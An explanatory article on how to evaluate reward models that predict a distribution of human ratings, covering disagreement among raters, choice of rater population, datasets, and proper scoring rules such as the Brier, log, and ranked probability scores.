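# Scoring reward models that predict a distribution of human ratings

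## Reward models that predict a distribution of ratings

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an AI system's response and returns a score that stands in for a person's judgment. Companies that build chatbots use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training stage that shifts a language model towards responses that score well. People could not rate every response generated during this training, so the reward model scores them instead. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several candidate answers. Most reward models return one number per response. A distributional reward model returns a probability distribution over ratings or rewards. For example, it might give a 50% chance that a rater awards a response four points out of four, and a 20% chance that the rater awards none. An evaluator can check these probabilities against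 the ratings people give, much as a weather service checks its rain forecasts against how often it rains.

Reward models learn from human judgments, which come as comparisons or as ratings. In a comparison, a person sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the probability that response a beats response b to their scores r(a) and r(b):

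P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Two responses with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Only the difference between the scores affects the prediction, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself.

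To collect ratings, people score each response on a fixed scale, often separately for attributes such as helpfulness and correctness. The model learns to predict these scores by minimizing squared error, and a weighted sum combines the attributes into one reward. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, points out that ratings preserve how much better one response is than another, which comparison labels omit.

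### What one number leaves out

Suppose half the raters give a response 0 out of 4 and the other half give it 4. The single score that minimizes squared error is the average, 2, which is the same score a dull response gets if everyone rates it 2. Because the score doesn't distinguish these cases, training a language model on it does not discourage responses that half its users love and the other half hate.

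Comparisons hide disagreement in a different way. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They prove that Bradley–Terry training then ranks responses by the Borda count, a voting rule that here means ranking each response by its average probability of beating the alternatives. In their example, most customers of an assistant for college applicants are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, for illustration, that mentioning the grant makes a response one point less useful to 80% of users and ten points more useful to the other 20%. Mentioning it adds 1.2 points of usefulness on average but loses four comparisons out of five,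 so the reward model gives it a lower score. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average usefulness from comparisons alone, however many there are.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports how much raters disagree in HelpSteer2, a public dataset with several ratings from 0 to 4 for each response. The helpfulness ratings spanned at least two points for 43% of responses, and 24% of responses had both low and high ratings. Some of this disagreement must be chance, since a few raters can split on a response even when most of the wider population agrees about it. Disagreement also depends on what people are asked to judge. In MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judge the same pair of responses, annotators were fully consistent on harmlessness for 87% of examples, but they preferred different responses on helpfulness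 for 43%.

### The forms a predicted distribution takes

The simplest distributional output is a mean and a variance, the two numbers that fix a Gaussian (normal) curve. Siththaranjan and colleagues train one version of their method, distributional preference learning (DPL), to give each response a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and they set the probability that a beats b to

Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) )

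where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response that wins and loses unpredictably ends up with a large σ. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, take ratings as their training data. Their model, URM, outputs a Gaussian for each attribute, and training makes the observed ratings as probable as possible under it.

A Gaussian is symmetric with one peak, however the model is trained. If half the raters mark a response 0 and half mark it 4, the best-fitting Gaussian has mean 2 and standard deviation 2. Its peak is at a rating nobody gave, almost a fifth of its probability is within half a point of that peak, and nearly a third is off the scale, below 0 or above 4. The Gaussian matches the spread of the ratings, which may be enough for an evaluator who only wants to know which responses divide people, but it poorly predicts how many raters will give each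 mark.

The meaning of the predicted spread depends on how the developers trained the model. Lou and colleagues also trained a version of URM by drawing a random score from its predicted Gaussian and penalizing the squared distance between that score and the rating. On average, this penalty equals the squared error of the mean plus the variance, so a smaller variance always lowers it, however much the raters disagreed. The predicted spread shrank to the order of 0.01, and this version's σ therefore does not predict human disagreement. It could easily be chosen by mistake because it was slightly better at ranking pairs of responses.

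Quantiles are more flexible. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the distribution lies. Dorka's quantile reward model, QRM, predicts 19 of them for each attribute, at 5%, 10% and so on up to 95%. It fits a separate linear regression for each quantile, using features from a frozen language model. For the evenly split response, the quantiles up to 45% should be 0 and those from 55% should be 4, which shows that the raters split into two groups. The quantiles don't describe the lowest and highest 5% of ratings, so a 2% minority who find a response offensive can go undetected. Separate regressions can also cross, putting the 40% quantile above the 45% one, which is impossible in a real distribution.

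A less obvious limit of QRM is that it merges attributes by taking a weighted average of their quantiles, combining the 20% quantile for helpfulness with the 20% quantile for harmlessness, and so on. Dorka describes the result as a mixture distribution, but averaging quantiles is different from mixing distributions. If everyone rates a response 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, equal weights give a single spike at 0.5, whereas a mixture would have peaks at 0 and 1. The averaged quantiles match the spread of people's overall scores only if the rater who is harshest on one attribute is harshest on all the others too. It is more reliable for an evaluator to check the attributes one at a time.

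A third family of models assigns a probability to each category on a rating scale. The predicted distribution can take any shape across the categories, including one with two peaks, and it needs no conversion before scoring because it has the same form as a histogram of ratings. It cannot show differences finer than a category. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling*, use six categories that combine three levels of helpfulness with harmless or harmful. Their model, DPRM, learns from the share of a group that chooses each category. Because they lacked real crowd data, they had a commercial language model simulate the group using a range of personas, so DPRM predicts the ratings of a simulated crowd. Converting the categories to rewards also loses information, because "not helpful, harmless" and "helpful, harmful" both become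 −1.

OPRM, the model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), needs no extra output layer. It prompts a language model for a mark from 1 to 9, takes the probabilities of the nine digits as the next token, and rescales them to sum to one. The basic training data are comparisons, and the training objective favours moving the winner's probability towards 9 and the loser's towards 1. The output therefore has the form of a forecast of ratings, but a 30% probability on the digit 7 isn't tied to 30% of any group of people. A further training step uses labels of good, normal or bad to steer responses into the top, middle or bottom third of the scale. This anchors the marks to quality, but still not to the share of people who would give each mark.

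The most recent approach produces samples from the distribution rather than a formula for it. Wang and colleagues adapt diffusion, the technique behind many image generators, in which a network turns random noise into a finished output step by step. In their diffusion reward model, DRM, the output is a set of rewards, one for each of 19 attributes. Each run gives one sample, and by default they draw 32. In principle the samples can follow a distribution of any shape, but estimates from them have sampling error. With 32 draws, an estimate of a 10% probability is typically off by about five percentage points. An evaluator must also sort the continuous samples into the categories of the rating scale. The spread of the samples depends partly on a sampler setting called guidance. At a value of 1, the sampler follows the trained network's prediction for the response. Wang and colleagues use 7,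 which exaggerates the effect of the particular prompt and response, so the samples no longer exactly follow the distribution the network learned.

A distribution learned only from comparisons is hard to compare with ratings, whatever its form. Multiplying every μ and σ in DPL by ten changes none of its predicted comparisons, so its scale is arbitrary and must be converted before it can be compared with ratings from 0 to 4. Comparisons can also miss real disagreement. If strict raters mark everything two points lower than lenient ones, but all of them agree that a is better than b, the comparisons are unanimous. Training on them yields almost no spread, even though the two groups' ratings of a differ by two points.

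### Disagreement is different from model doubt

Papers on reward models use "uncertainty" to mean both the spread of human judgments (aleatoric uncertainty) and how far off the model's estimate may be (epistemic uncertainty). More training data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not the disagreement among people.

A reward model can give a response a 50% chance of a top rating either because raters disagree or because the model has seen too little relevant data. Suppose a user asks for a joke about his own baldness and gets a cruel one, and the training data contain ten thousand ratings of similar jokes, half at the top of the scale and half at the bottom. A 50/50 forecast is then correct and well supported. Twenty models trained on different portions of the data would all predict about 50/50, and another ten thousand ratings would barely change the forecast. For a legal letter in a language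 that the training data hardly cover, three models that differ only in their random starting points might predict a 90%, a 50% and a 10% chance of a top rating. These also average to 50%, but a few hundred relevant ratings could change that figure to almost any value.

Researchers have built separate tools for measuring a reward model's own uncertainty. Lou and colleagues train three URMs with different random seeds and take the largest gap between their rewards as a sign that the models lack the relevant knowledge. *RewardUQ* (2026) covers models that put upper and lower confidence bounds around each reward to express the uncertainty that comes from a finite training set. These bounds should narrow as data accumulate, but Siththaranjan and colleagues stress that DPL's spread need not shrink to a point even with infinite data.

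In practice, a predicted distribution can mix the model's uncertainty with disagreement among annotators. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* presents the spread of OPRM's output as a measure of both. Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained *Z-Reward*, a reward model for generated images, mostly on one score per image, and they state that its distribution expresses the model's uncertainty over neighbouring scores rather than an observed distribution of annotators' scores. URM's variance is supposed to represent the spread of human ratings, but Lou and colleagues found that it grew much larger on multiplication problems, which they chose as unfamiliar material. One of their examples is 233 × 6,124 with the answer 1,426,892. That answer is correct, and people with a calculator would have little to disagree about, so the wide distribution there must mostly reflect the model's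 uncertainty.

If a model's data leave it equally likely that 90% or 10% of people will like a letter, then 50% is the right probability that the next reader likes it. But it would be a mistake to read that 50% as evidence that people are evenly divided. Collecting one rating per response cannot expose this mistake, because a like is just as probable when people are evenly divided as when the model is unsure which way most of them lean.

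### The parallel with weather forecasting

Meteorologists have long had to judge forecasts that are distributions. A modern weather service runs its computer model many times from slightly different estimates of the current state of the atmosphere, and this ensemble of runs gives a distribution for tomorrow's temperature or rain. Only one outcome is then observed, so a single day's weather cannot show whether a 30% forecast of rain was right.

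Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, say that a forecaster that predicts a distribution should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Calibration is the agreement between the predicted probabilities and what happens. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2004), in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, say that events given probability p should occur with relative frequency p. For example, across all the cases where a reward model gives a 30% chance of a top mark, about 30% of the ratings should be top marks. Sharpness is how concentrated the predicted distributions are, so one can compute it from the forecasts alone.

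Calibration alone is not enough to make a predicted distribution useful. In a simulation from the 2007 paper, the state of the atmosphere on each occasion is a random number, and the outcome varies around that number with a variance of 1. One forecaster knows the state and issues a distribution centred on it, also with variance 1. Another ignores the state and always issues the long-run distribution, which has variance 2. A standard calibration check over 10,000 occasions did not separate the two forecasters. Similarly, a reward model that predicted the overall rating frequencies for every response, whatever its quality, would be calibrated but would have no value for choosing between responses.

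Sharpness alone is worse than calibration alone, because a model can be perfectly sharp by putting 100% on one rating every time. This is why the stated aim makes sharpness secondary to calibration. The correct forecast for the baldness joke is 50/50, and any narrower forecast would be falsely precise. A good distributional reward model predicts a wider spread of ratings where people disagree more.

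Unlike a day's weather, which happens once, a response can be rated many times. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery suppose a true distribution behind each outcome but call it hypothetical, because nobody can repeat the same day to sample from it. With enough raters, an evaluator can closely estimate the distribution of a response's ratings. A hundred ratings of the legal letter, for example, would show whether people disagree about it or whether the model just lacked information. Many datasets hold only one rating per item, which leaves the evaluator no better off than a meteorologist. Where several people did rate each item, there are often just three to five of them, which is enough for only a rough estimate of the distribution. Unlike a meteorologist, the evaluator must also decide whom to ask, because the distribution of ratings depends on who the raters are.

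## Deciding whose ratings the model forecasts and collecting them

An evaluator must define the outcome before scoring a forecast of it. For a distributional reward model, the outcome can be the rating that one person, drawn at random from a named population, would give a response under stated instructions.

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) develops this idea for classifiers. It assumes that each item has its own distribution of labels across the population and that each rater's label is an independent draw from it. It defines a classifier's value as its expected score against one random rater per item. The paper proves that an evaluator with several raters should score the classifier against each rater separately and then average the scores. Scoring against the majority vote can mislead. If 60% of people would label an item positive, a classifier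 that labels it positive agrees with 60% of people, but the probability that it agrees with the majority vote approaches 100% as the number of raters grows.

This definition suits judgments of helpfulness, tone or taste, where people can validly differ. It makes more sense to check the arithmetic when scoring an answer to 233 × 6,124. Resnick and colleagues likewise recommend scoring against the truth when all mistakes do equal harm and the truth is available, for example from a biopsy that settles whether a patient has a tumour.

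### Naming the population

"Human ratings" is too vague a target because a model's scores can correlate with one group's ratings and barely correlate with another's. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows this with SummEval, a public set of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had a language model rate the same summaries and compared its scores with each panel's average. Across the four qualities, the correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers.

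Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at more than 0.6 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not clicking at random. A weak judge does not explain the gap either, because the experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the model did, and a model 64 times larger than the smallest one tested came much closer to the experts but no closer to the crowd. The experts' ratings differed between the 16 systems that wrote the summaries, while the crowdworkers' ratings varied with the news article and hardly at all with the system. These correlations concern average ratings, but a forecast that gets the average wrong also gets the distribution wrong, so a model that predicted one panel well would be nearly useless for the other. Both panels would have passed the usual check on rating quality, which tests whether a panel is consistent.

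Narayanan does not identify the cause. Both panels received the same instructions, but the experts rated twice and saw each other's first scores before the second round. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between rounds. Ratings given after seeing other people's scores are not independent, and they vary less than ratings given alone. A description of the target should therefore include the procedure as well as the people. For example, it might read "adults in Canada who use a chatbot every week, rating alone, from 0 to 4 for helpfulness", followed by the instructions they received.

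### Real disagreement and careless ratings

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, separates errors, such as slips of attention, from the variation that remains when people give their best judgment. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, in *VariErr NLI*, classify a label as variation if the person's reason for it is valid and as an error if it isn't. An evaluator usually wants the model to forecast only the variation.

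Even a few careless raters can distort the test. Suppose every attentive rater would give a response 4 on a scale from 0 to 4, but 10% of raters choose a mark at random. On average, 92% of the ratings will be 4, and each of the other marks will get 2%. A model that had learned to expect some random ratings would then score better than one that put 100% on 4, even though the second model would be right about the attentive raters.

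In data on AI responses, most disagreement seems to be real. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, read examples from HelpSteer2 and MultiPref in which annotators preferred different responses, and recorded the likely causes, sometimes several for one example. Differing tastes in length contributed to 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases and 38% of the MultiPref cases. Prompts with more than one sensible reading contributed to about a fifth of each. Mistakes in the responses, which some people miss or mind less, contributed to 24% and 14% respectively. These causes are the researchers' interpretations, so they don't rule out carelessness in any particular case.

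Questions with a known answer help to find careless raters. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a study of how similar AI responses are, which included identical pairs that any attentive annotator should have noticed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of preferences between chatbot answers, the researchers removed 151 of 972 judgments because of failed attention checks, incomplete answers or other abnormal behaviour. Changes in disagreement over time can also point to carelessness. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), annotators labelled political text in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. In every batch, they confused "negative" with "neutral" more than any other pair of labels, which the researchers attributed to indirect wording. In later batches, confusion grew across all pairs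 of labels, which suggests that some annotators had stopped paying attention.

An evaluator should set the rules for excluding raters before seeing the results. The rules should not exclude people for disagreeing with the majority, because that would remove the disagreement the model is supposed to forecast.

### What repeat ratings reveal

People also change their own ratings when asked again. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) asked 16 crowdworkers to label 50 items on each of four language tasks, then relabel them two weeks later. The workers repeated their own label 74.2% of the time, while two different workers agreed 66.7% of the time. The researchers had picked items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so both figures are probably lower than for typical items. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people who returned after three days preferred the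 same response as before in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Ratings were steadier in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, where every repeated similarity rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale.

Ratings can have the same distribution whether people disagree with each other or each person rates inconsistently. Suppose half the population always rates a response 4 and the other half always rates it 0. Or suppose every person rates it 4 half the time and 0 the rest of the time. A 50/50 forecast of the next rating is correct in both cases, but only in the first could a company please more people by showing the two halves different responses. Telling the cases apart requires repeat ratings from the same people, which would match their earlier ratings every time in the first case and only half the time in the second.

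It is harder to learn from repeat ratings why people are inconsistent. Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that raters who repeat their own ratings but disagree with each other have different perspectives, while disagreement among raters who change their own ratings points to an ambiguous item or poor work. But when two experts labelled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, their labels did not match the raters' pattern of agreement.

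The timing of the second round also matters, because raters who see an item again within minutes may remember their answer, and after a longer gap they may have changed how they use the scale. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rated 250 texts a second time. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.68, which was higher than the correlation between either annotator's new and old scores. They had apparently moved towards a shared reading of the scale, in which case the second round measured a different target from the first. An evaluator should not count a repeat as an extra member of the panel, because two ratings from one person are not independent draws from the population.

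### Datasets with individual ratings

Many datasets publish only an average or a majority vote, which can't be used to score a predicted distribution. The table lists five that keep each person's answer. Their descriptions come from Zhang and colleagues, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) and *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026).

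| Dataset | What people judged | Possible answers | Items | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness of each of two AI responses | Five marks | About 12,000 pairs | 3–5 |
| MultiPref | Which of two AI responses is better | Either one, slightly or significantly, or a tie | About 10,000 pairs | 4 |
| DICES-350 | Safety of chatbot conversations | Three categories | 350 | 123 |
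| DICES-990 | Safety of chatbot conversations | Safe or unsafe, in Kohli's version | 990 | About 70 |
| ChaosNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Entailment, neutral or contradiction | 3,113 | 100 |

HelpSteer2 is the closest match to a distributional reward model's task, but the usual public version leaves out the samples with the most disagreement, so testing on that version would favour forecasts that are too narrow. Zhang and colleagues released the individual annotations with those samples included. They number the ratings 1 to 5, while other papers use 0 to 4, so an evaluator must check that the model and the data use the same numbering. MultiPref contains comparisons, which can test a predicted preference split but not a predicted distribution of ratings.

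The two DICES sets have panels large enough to estimate each conversation's rating distribution quite precisely, but they cover only safety. ChaosNLI doesn't rate the quality of AI responses, so it is useful mainly for trying out evaluation methods. None of the five sets combines large panels with ratings of general response quality. In all five, the population is whoever the creators recruited, which may differ from the users an AI company cares about.

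### Many responses or many raters

An evaluator who collects new data can spread a budget thinly over many responses or concentrate it on a few. Suppose there are N responses with K ratings each, and the final result is the forecast's score averaged over all the ratings. The sampling variance of that average is

V(between) / N + V(within) / (N × K)

where V(between) is how much the expected score varies from one response to another, and V(within) is how much it varies among raters of the same response. For a fixed budget, N × K is constant, so only the first term changes, and it is smallest when every rating goes to a new response. If the two variances are equal, spending 3,000 ratings on 60 responses with 50 raters each gives a standard error five times as large as spending them on 3,000 responses with one rater each. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*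 (2024) reports a similar result for ranking systems: one rating on each of n documents gave more stable rankings than two ratings on each of half as many.

A single rating cannot show which responses divide people, which is a reason to use more raters. Pandita and colleagues simulated how many ratings it takes to tell two models apart at the 5% significance level, where one model drew its answers from the same distribution as the raters and the other had some noise mixed in. With settings fitted to DICES-350, accuracy against the majority vote needed 1,000 ratings and worked best with one rater per conversation. Total variation, which here is the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of answer shares, needed only 500 and worked best with 80 raters per conversation. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also supports using many raters,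 finding that as many as 100 responses per item can make a comparison more reproducible for the same budget.

This advice is hard to take literally, because 500 ratings at 80 raters per conversation cover only about six conversations. Six may be enough in a simulation that draws every conversation's answer shares from one simple distribution, but six real conversations could not represent the range of topics and requests that people bring to a chatbot. Pandita and colleagues found that, with the same 500 ratings, the confidence interval for total variation was narrowest at seven raters per conversation. Their simulated models also gave sampled answers, whereas a distributional reward model can supply probabilities directly.

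Kohli measured how many raters are enough for training. For each training item in ChaosNLI, Kohli drew between 3 and 100 of the 100 annotators at random, trained a language model on the resulting label shares, and compared its predictions on other items with the label shares from all 100 annotators. The two measures were KL divergence and entropy correlation. KL divergence is the sum of h × log(h/p) over the labels, where h is the human share and p is the predicted share, and it is zero when the two match on every label. Entropy is zero when everyone picks the same label and highest when the labels are evenly split, so the correlation between the model's entropy and the annotators' measures how well the model predicts which items divide people. The table shows how much each panel size improved on training with the majority label, as a percentage of the improvement from using all 100 annotators.

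| Annotators per training item | KL divergence | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

KL divergence levels off near 10 annotators, while entropy correlation levels off somewhere between 20 and 50. According to Kohli, this is because KL divergence depends mostly on the share of the most common label, which a few annotators are enough to estimate, while entropy also depends on the rarer labels. A smaller experiment on DICES-990 showed the same pattern, where three annotators gave 90% of the improvement in KL divergence and 62% of the improvement in entropy correlation.

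These thresholds apply to training labels for language inference. They can't be used to decide how many people should rate each test response, because a model can average out noise across more than 2,000 training items, while each test histogram keeps its noise. Kohli also held the number of items fixed, so the experiment doesn't show how to divide a budget between more items and more raters per item. Kohli's comparison of small panels with the full set of 100 annotators is more relevant to testing. The entropy of three annotators' labels correlated at only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100, rising to 0.74 with ten annotators and 0.85 with twenty. Three annotators are therefore too few to identify reliably which items people disagree about, even before accounting for the bias that small panels introduce.

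An evaluator who wants both a precise average score and a good view of how raters disagree can split the ratings between the two goals. With 6,000 ratings, for instance, 3,000 responses could get one rating each, and 60 responses chosen at random from the rest could get 50 each.

### Putting outputs on the rating scale

To score a model, the evaluator needs its probability for each mark that raters could give. Models that predict a probability for each category already provide this. With a model that produces samples, the evaluator can round each one to the nearest mark and count them. With quantiles, interpolation gives the share of the distribution below each boundary between marks, once any crossed quantiles are back in order. A Gaussian needs cutting halfway between marks:

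P(rating = k) = Φ( (k + ½ − μ) / σ ) − Φ( (k − ½ − μ) / σ )

The lowest mark also includes all the probability below it, and the highest mark includes all the probability above it. For the response that half the raters mark 0 and half mark 4, the best-fitting Gaussian has mean 2 and standard deviation 2. It converts to a forecast of 23%, 17%, 20%, 17% and 23% for the marks 0 to 4. The conversion brings the off-scale probability back onto the scale, but more than half the forecast is still on marks 1 to 3, which no rater gave.

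All of this assumes that the model's scores are in rating points. The scores of a model trained only on comparisons are not, because people compare responses to the same prompt and training uses only the differences between those responses' scores. Adding 10 to every score for one prompt and subtracting 5 from every score for another wouldn't change how well the model fits its training data, so a score of 3 on a coding question may not mean the same thing as a score of 3 on a poem.

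Comparisons that record the strength of a preference can fix the size of a unit of reward, but they leave the zero point arbitrary. For example, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to treat a reward difference of less than 0.5 as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one.

To place such a model on an absolute scale, the evaluator needs some ratings from the target population. For marks from 0 to 4, one option is to fit four cut points, c₀ to c₃, so that

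P(rating ≤ k) = Φ( (c_k − μ) / σ )

and to choose the values that make those ratings as probable as possible. The responses used for fitting must be separate from the test responses, and the resulting score belongs to the model and the cut points together. If a rival model was trained on ratings, it should get the same chance to adjust to the new data.

The same method can turn a single-number reward model into a forecaster, with that number as μ and one σ fitted for all responses. But two responses with equal scores will then get the same forecast, even if readers agree that one is dull and disagree about the other. Cut points shared by all prompts also cannot correct arbitrary shifts in the scores between prompts.

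### Why two rating distributions do not fix the preference split

A perfect forecast of each response's rating distribution may not determine how many people prefer one response to the other. Suppose half the raters give response A a 4 and half give it a 1, while half give response B a 3 and half give it a 0. If the raters who give A a 4 also give B a 3, the others give 1 and 0, so 100% prefer A. If the raters who give A a 4 give B a 0, the others give 1 and 3, so only 50% prefer A. If each person's two ratings are independent, the four combinations are equally common and A has the higher rating in three of them, so 75% prefer A.

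The DPL formula for the probability that a beats b assumes independence, because it adds the two variances. More generally, the variance of the difference between the two ratings is

σ(a)² + σ(b)² − 2ρσ(a)σ(b)

where ρ is the correlation between the marks that the same person gives the two responses. In the example, ρ is 1 when the same people are generous to both, −1 when they are opposed and 0 when the ratings are independent. Zhang and colleagues expected people to rate similar responses alike, so during training they based ρ on the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. They left it out when testing the model.

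An evaluator who wants to test a predicted preference split as well as predicted ratings should have the same people rate both responses and should record who gave each rating. HelpSteer2's annotators rated both responses in a pair, so an evaluator can count from their individual annotations how many people rated A higher. If different groups had rated A and B, the ratings in the example would be consistent with anywhere from 50% to 100% of people preferring A.

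## Choosing a proper scoring rule

A scoring rule takes a forecast and one person's rating, and returns a number. The evaluator averages this number over every rating in the test set and compares models by their averages. Lower is better for most of the scores below, though some papers reverse the sign.

Some scoring rules that look sensible can give a wrong distribution a better score than the correct one. Suppose 60% of people would rate a response 4 and 40% would rate it 0, and a forecast's score is the probability it gave to the rating that occurred. The correct forecast scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average. A forecast of 100% for 4 averages 0.60, even though it leaves out the 40% who would give a 0. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls this rule the linear score and shows that it is not proper, despite its intuitive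 appeal.

Weather forecasters faced the same problem much earlier. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that a forecaster often had to either ignore the scoring system or hedge by issuing the forecast that would score best instead of the one he believed. Brier proposed a score that removes the incentive to hedge.

### Propriety, and a proof for the Brier score

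Let q be the true rating distribution of a response, so that qᵢ is the share of the population that would give it rating i. Let p be the forecast and S(p, i) the score when a rater gives i. The rule S is proper if

Σᵢ qᵢ S(q, i) ≤ Σᵢ qᵢ S(p, i) for every p and q

The left side is the expected score of a model that predicts the true distribution q, and the right side is that of a model that predicts p. The rule is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q.

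The Brier score is

B(p, i) = Σⱼ (pⱼ − oⱼ)²

where oⱼ is 1 for the rating that occurred and 0 for every other rating. It runs from 0, for full confidence in the right mark, to 2, for full confidence in a wrong one. To see that it is strictly proper, take one mark j. The outcome oⱼ is 1 with probability qⱼ and 0 otherwise, so the expected value of (pⱼ − oⱼ)² is

pⱼ² − 2pⱼqⱼ + qⱼ = (pⱼ − qⱼ)² + qⱼ(1 − qⱼ)

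Adding up over the marks gives an expected Brier score of

Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ)² + Σⱼ qⱼ(1 − qⱼ)

The second sum doesn't depend on the forecast. The first is zero if p = q and positive otherwise, so only the true distribution gets the best expected score.

The evaluator doesn't need to know q for this to work. One rating per response is enough if it comes from a random member of the population and the test set is large. Scoring against each rater separately also avoids the difficulty of measuring a Wasserstein, Manhattan or Jensen–Shannon distance from a small panel's histogram.

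### The log score, the RPS and the CRPS

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the log score in 1952:

L(p, i) = −ln pᵢ

The log score depends only on the probability that the forecast gave to the rating that occurred. Machine learning researchers call it cross-entropy loss, and minimizing it is the same as maximum likelihood estimation. A forecast's expected log score exceeds that of the true distribution by the KL divergence between them, which is zero only when they match, so the log score is also strictly proper.

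The meteorologist Edward Epstein introduced the ranked probability score in 1969 for categories that have an order. On a scale from 0 to 4 it is

RPS(p, i) = Σₖ (Pₖ − Oₖ)², for k = 0, 1, 2, 3

where Pₖ is the predicted probability of a rating of k or lower, and Oₖ is 1 if the actual rating was k or lower and 0 if it was higher. The RPS therefore scores four yes/no forecasts: whether the rating will be 0, whether it will be at most 1, and so on. The proof for the Brier score works at each step with cumulative probabilities in place of single ones, so the RPS is strictly proper as well.

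Papers scale these scores differently. Many divide the RPS by the number of steps between marks, which turns 0.98 on a five-mark scale into 0.245. For yes/no events, many count the squared error only for "yes" instead of for both "yes" and "no", which halves Brier's original figure. An evaluator comparing results across papers has to check both conventions.

For ratings on a continuous scale, such as a slider, the sum becomes an integral. James Matheson and Robert Winkler published the continuous ranked probability score in 1976:

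CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the predicted probability of a rating of z or lower, y is the actual rating, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 when y is at most z and 0 otherwise. Gneiting and Raftery use an equivalent form that is easier to compute from samples:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The result is in rating points. If the forecast is a single number, the second term vanishes and the CRPS is the absolute error, so single-number and distributional models can compete on the same score. If the forecast puts all its probability on whole marks, the CRPS equals the RPS.

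A Gaussian forecast needs no sampling. With z = (y − μ)/σ, and φ and Φ for the normal density and cumulative distribution,

CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ]

### Four forecasts with the same mean

Suppose 40% of people would rate a response 0, 10% would rate it 1, nobody would rate it 2, 10% would rate it 3 and 40% would rate it 4. The table shows the expected scores of four forecasts, each with a mean of 2.

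| Forecast for marks 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | RPS | Brier score | Log score | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.4 (the truth) | 0.98 | 0.66 | 1.19 | 3.40 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.08 | 0.80 | 1.61 | 3.40 |
| 0.05, 0.2, 0.5, 0.2, 0.05 | 1.35 | 1.175 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1.80 | 2.00 | infinite | 3.40 |

The RPS column is calculated from the true cumulative shares, which are 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. Even a perfect forecast has an expected penalty of Q(1 − Q) at each step, where Q is the true cumulative share, and these penalties add up to 0.24 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.98. The uniform forecast has cumulative probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which miss the true shares by 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The squares of these errors add 0.10 to the expected penalty. The squared errors add 0.37 for the forecast that peaks at 2 and 0.82 for the one that is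 certain of 2.

The truth has a Brier score of 1 − (0.16 + 0.01 + 0 + 0.01 + 0.16) = 0.66. The uniform forecast, the peaked forecast and certainty of 2 score 0.14, 0.515 and 1.34 more than that, which are the sums of the squared errors in their individual probabilities. The truth has a log score of 0.8 × 0.916 + 0.2 × 2.303 = 1.19, because 80% of ratings fall on marks with a probability of 0.4 and 20% on marks with a probability of 0.1. The uniform forecast scores ln 5 = 1.61 for every rating, and the peaked forecast averages 0.8 × 3.00 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 2.72. Certainty of 2 has an infinite log score because it assigns zero probability to every rating people give.

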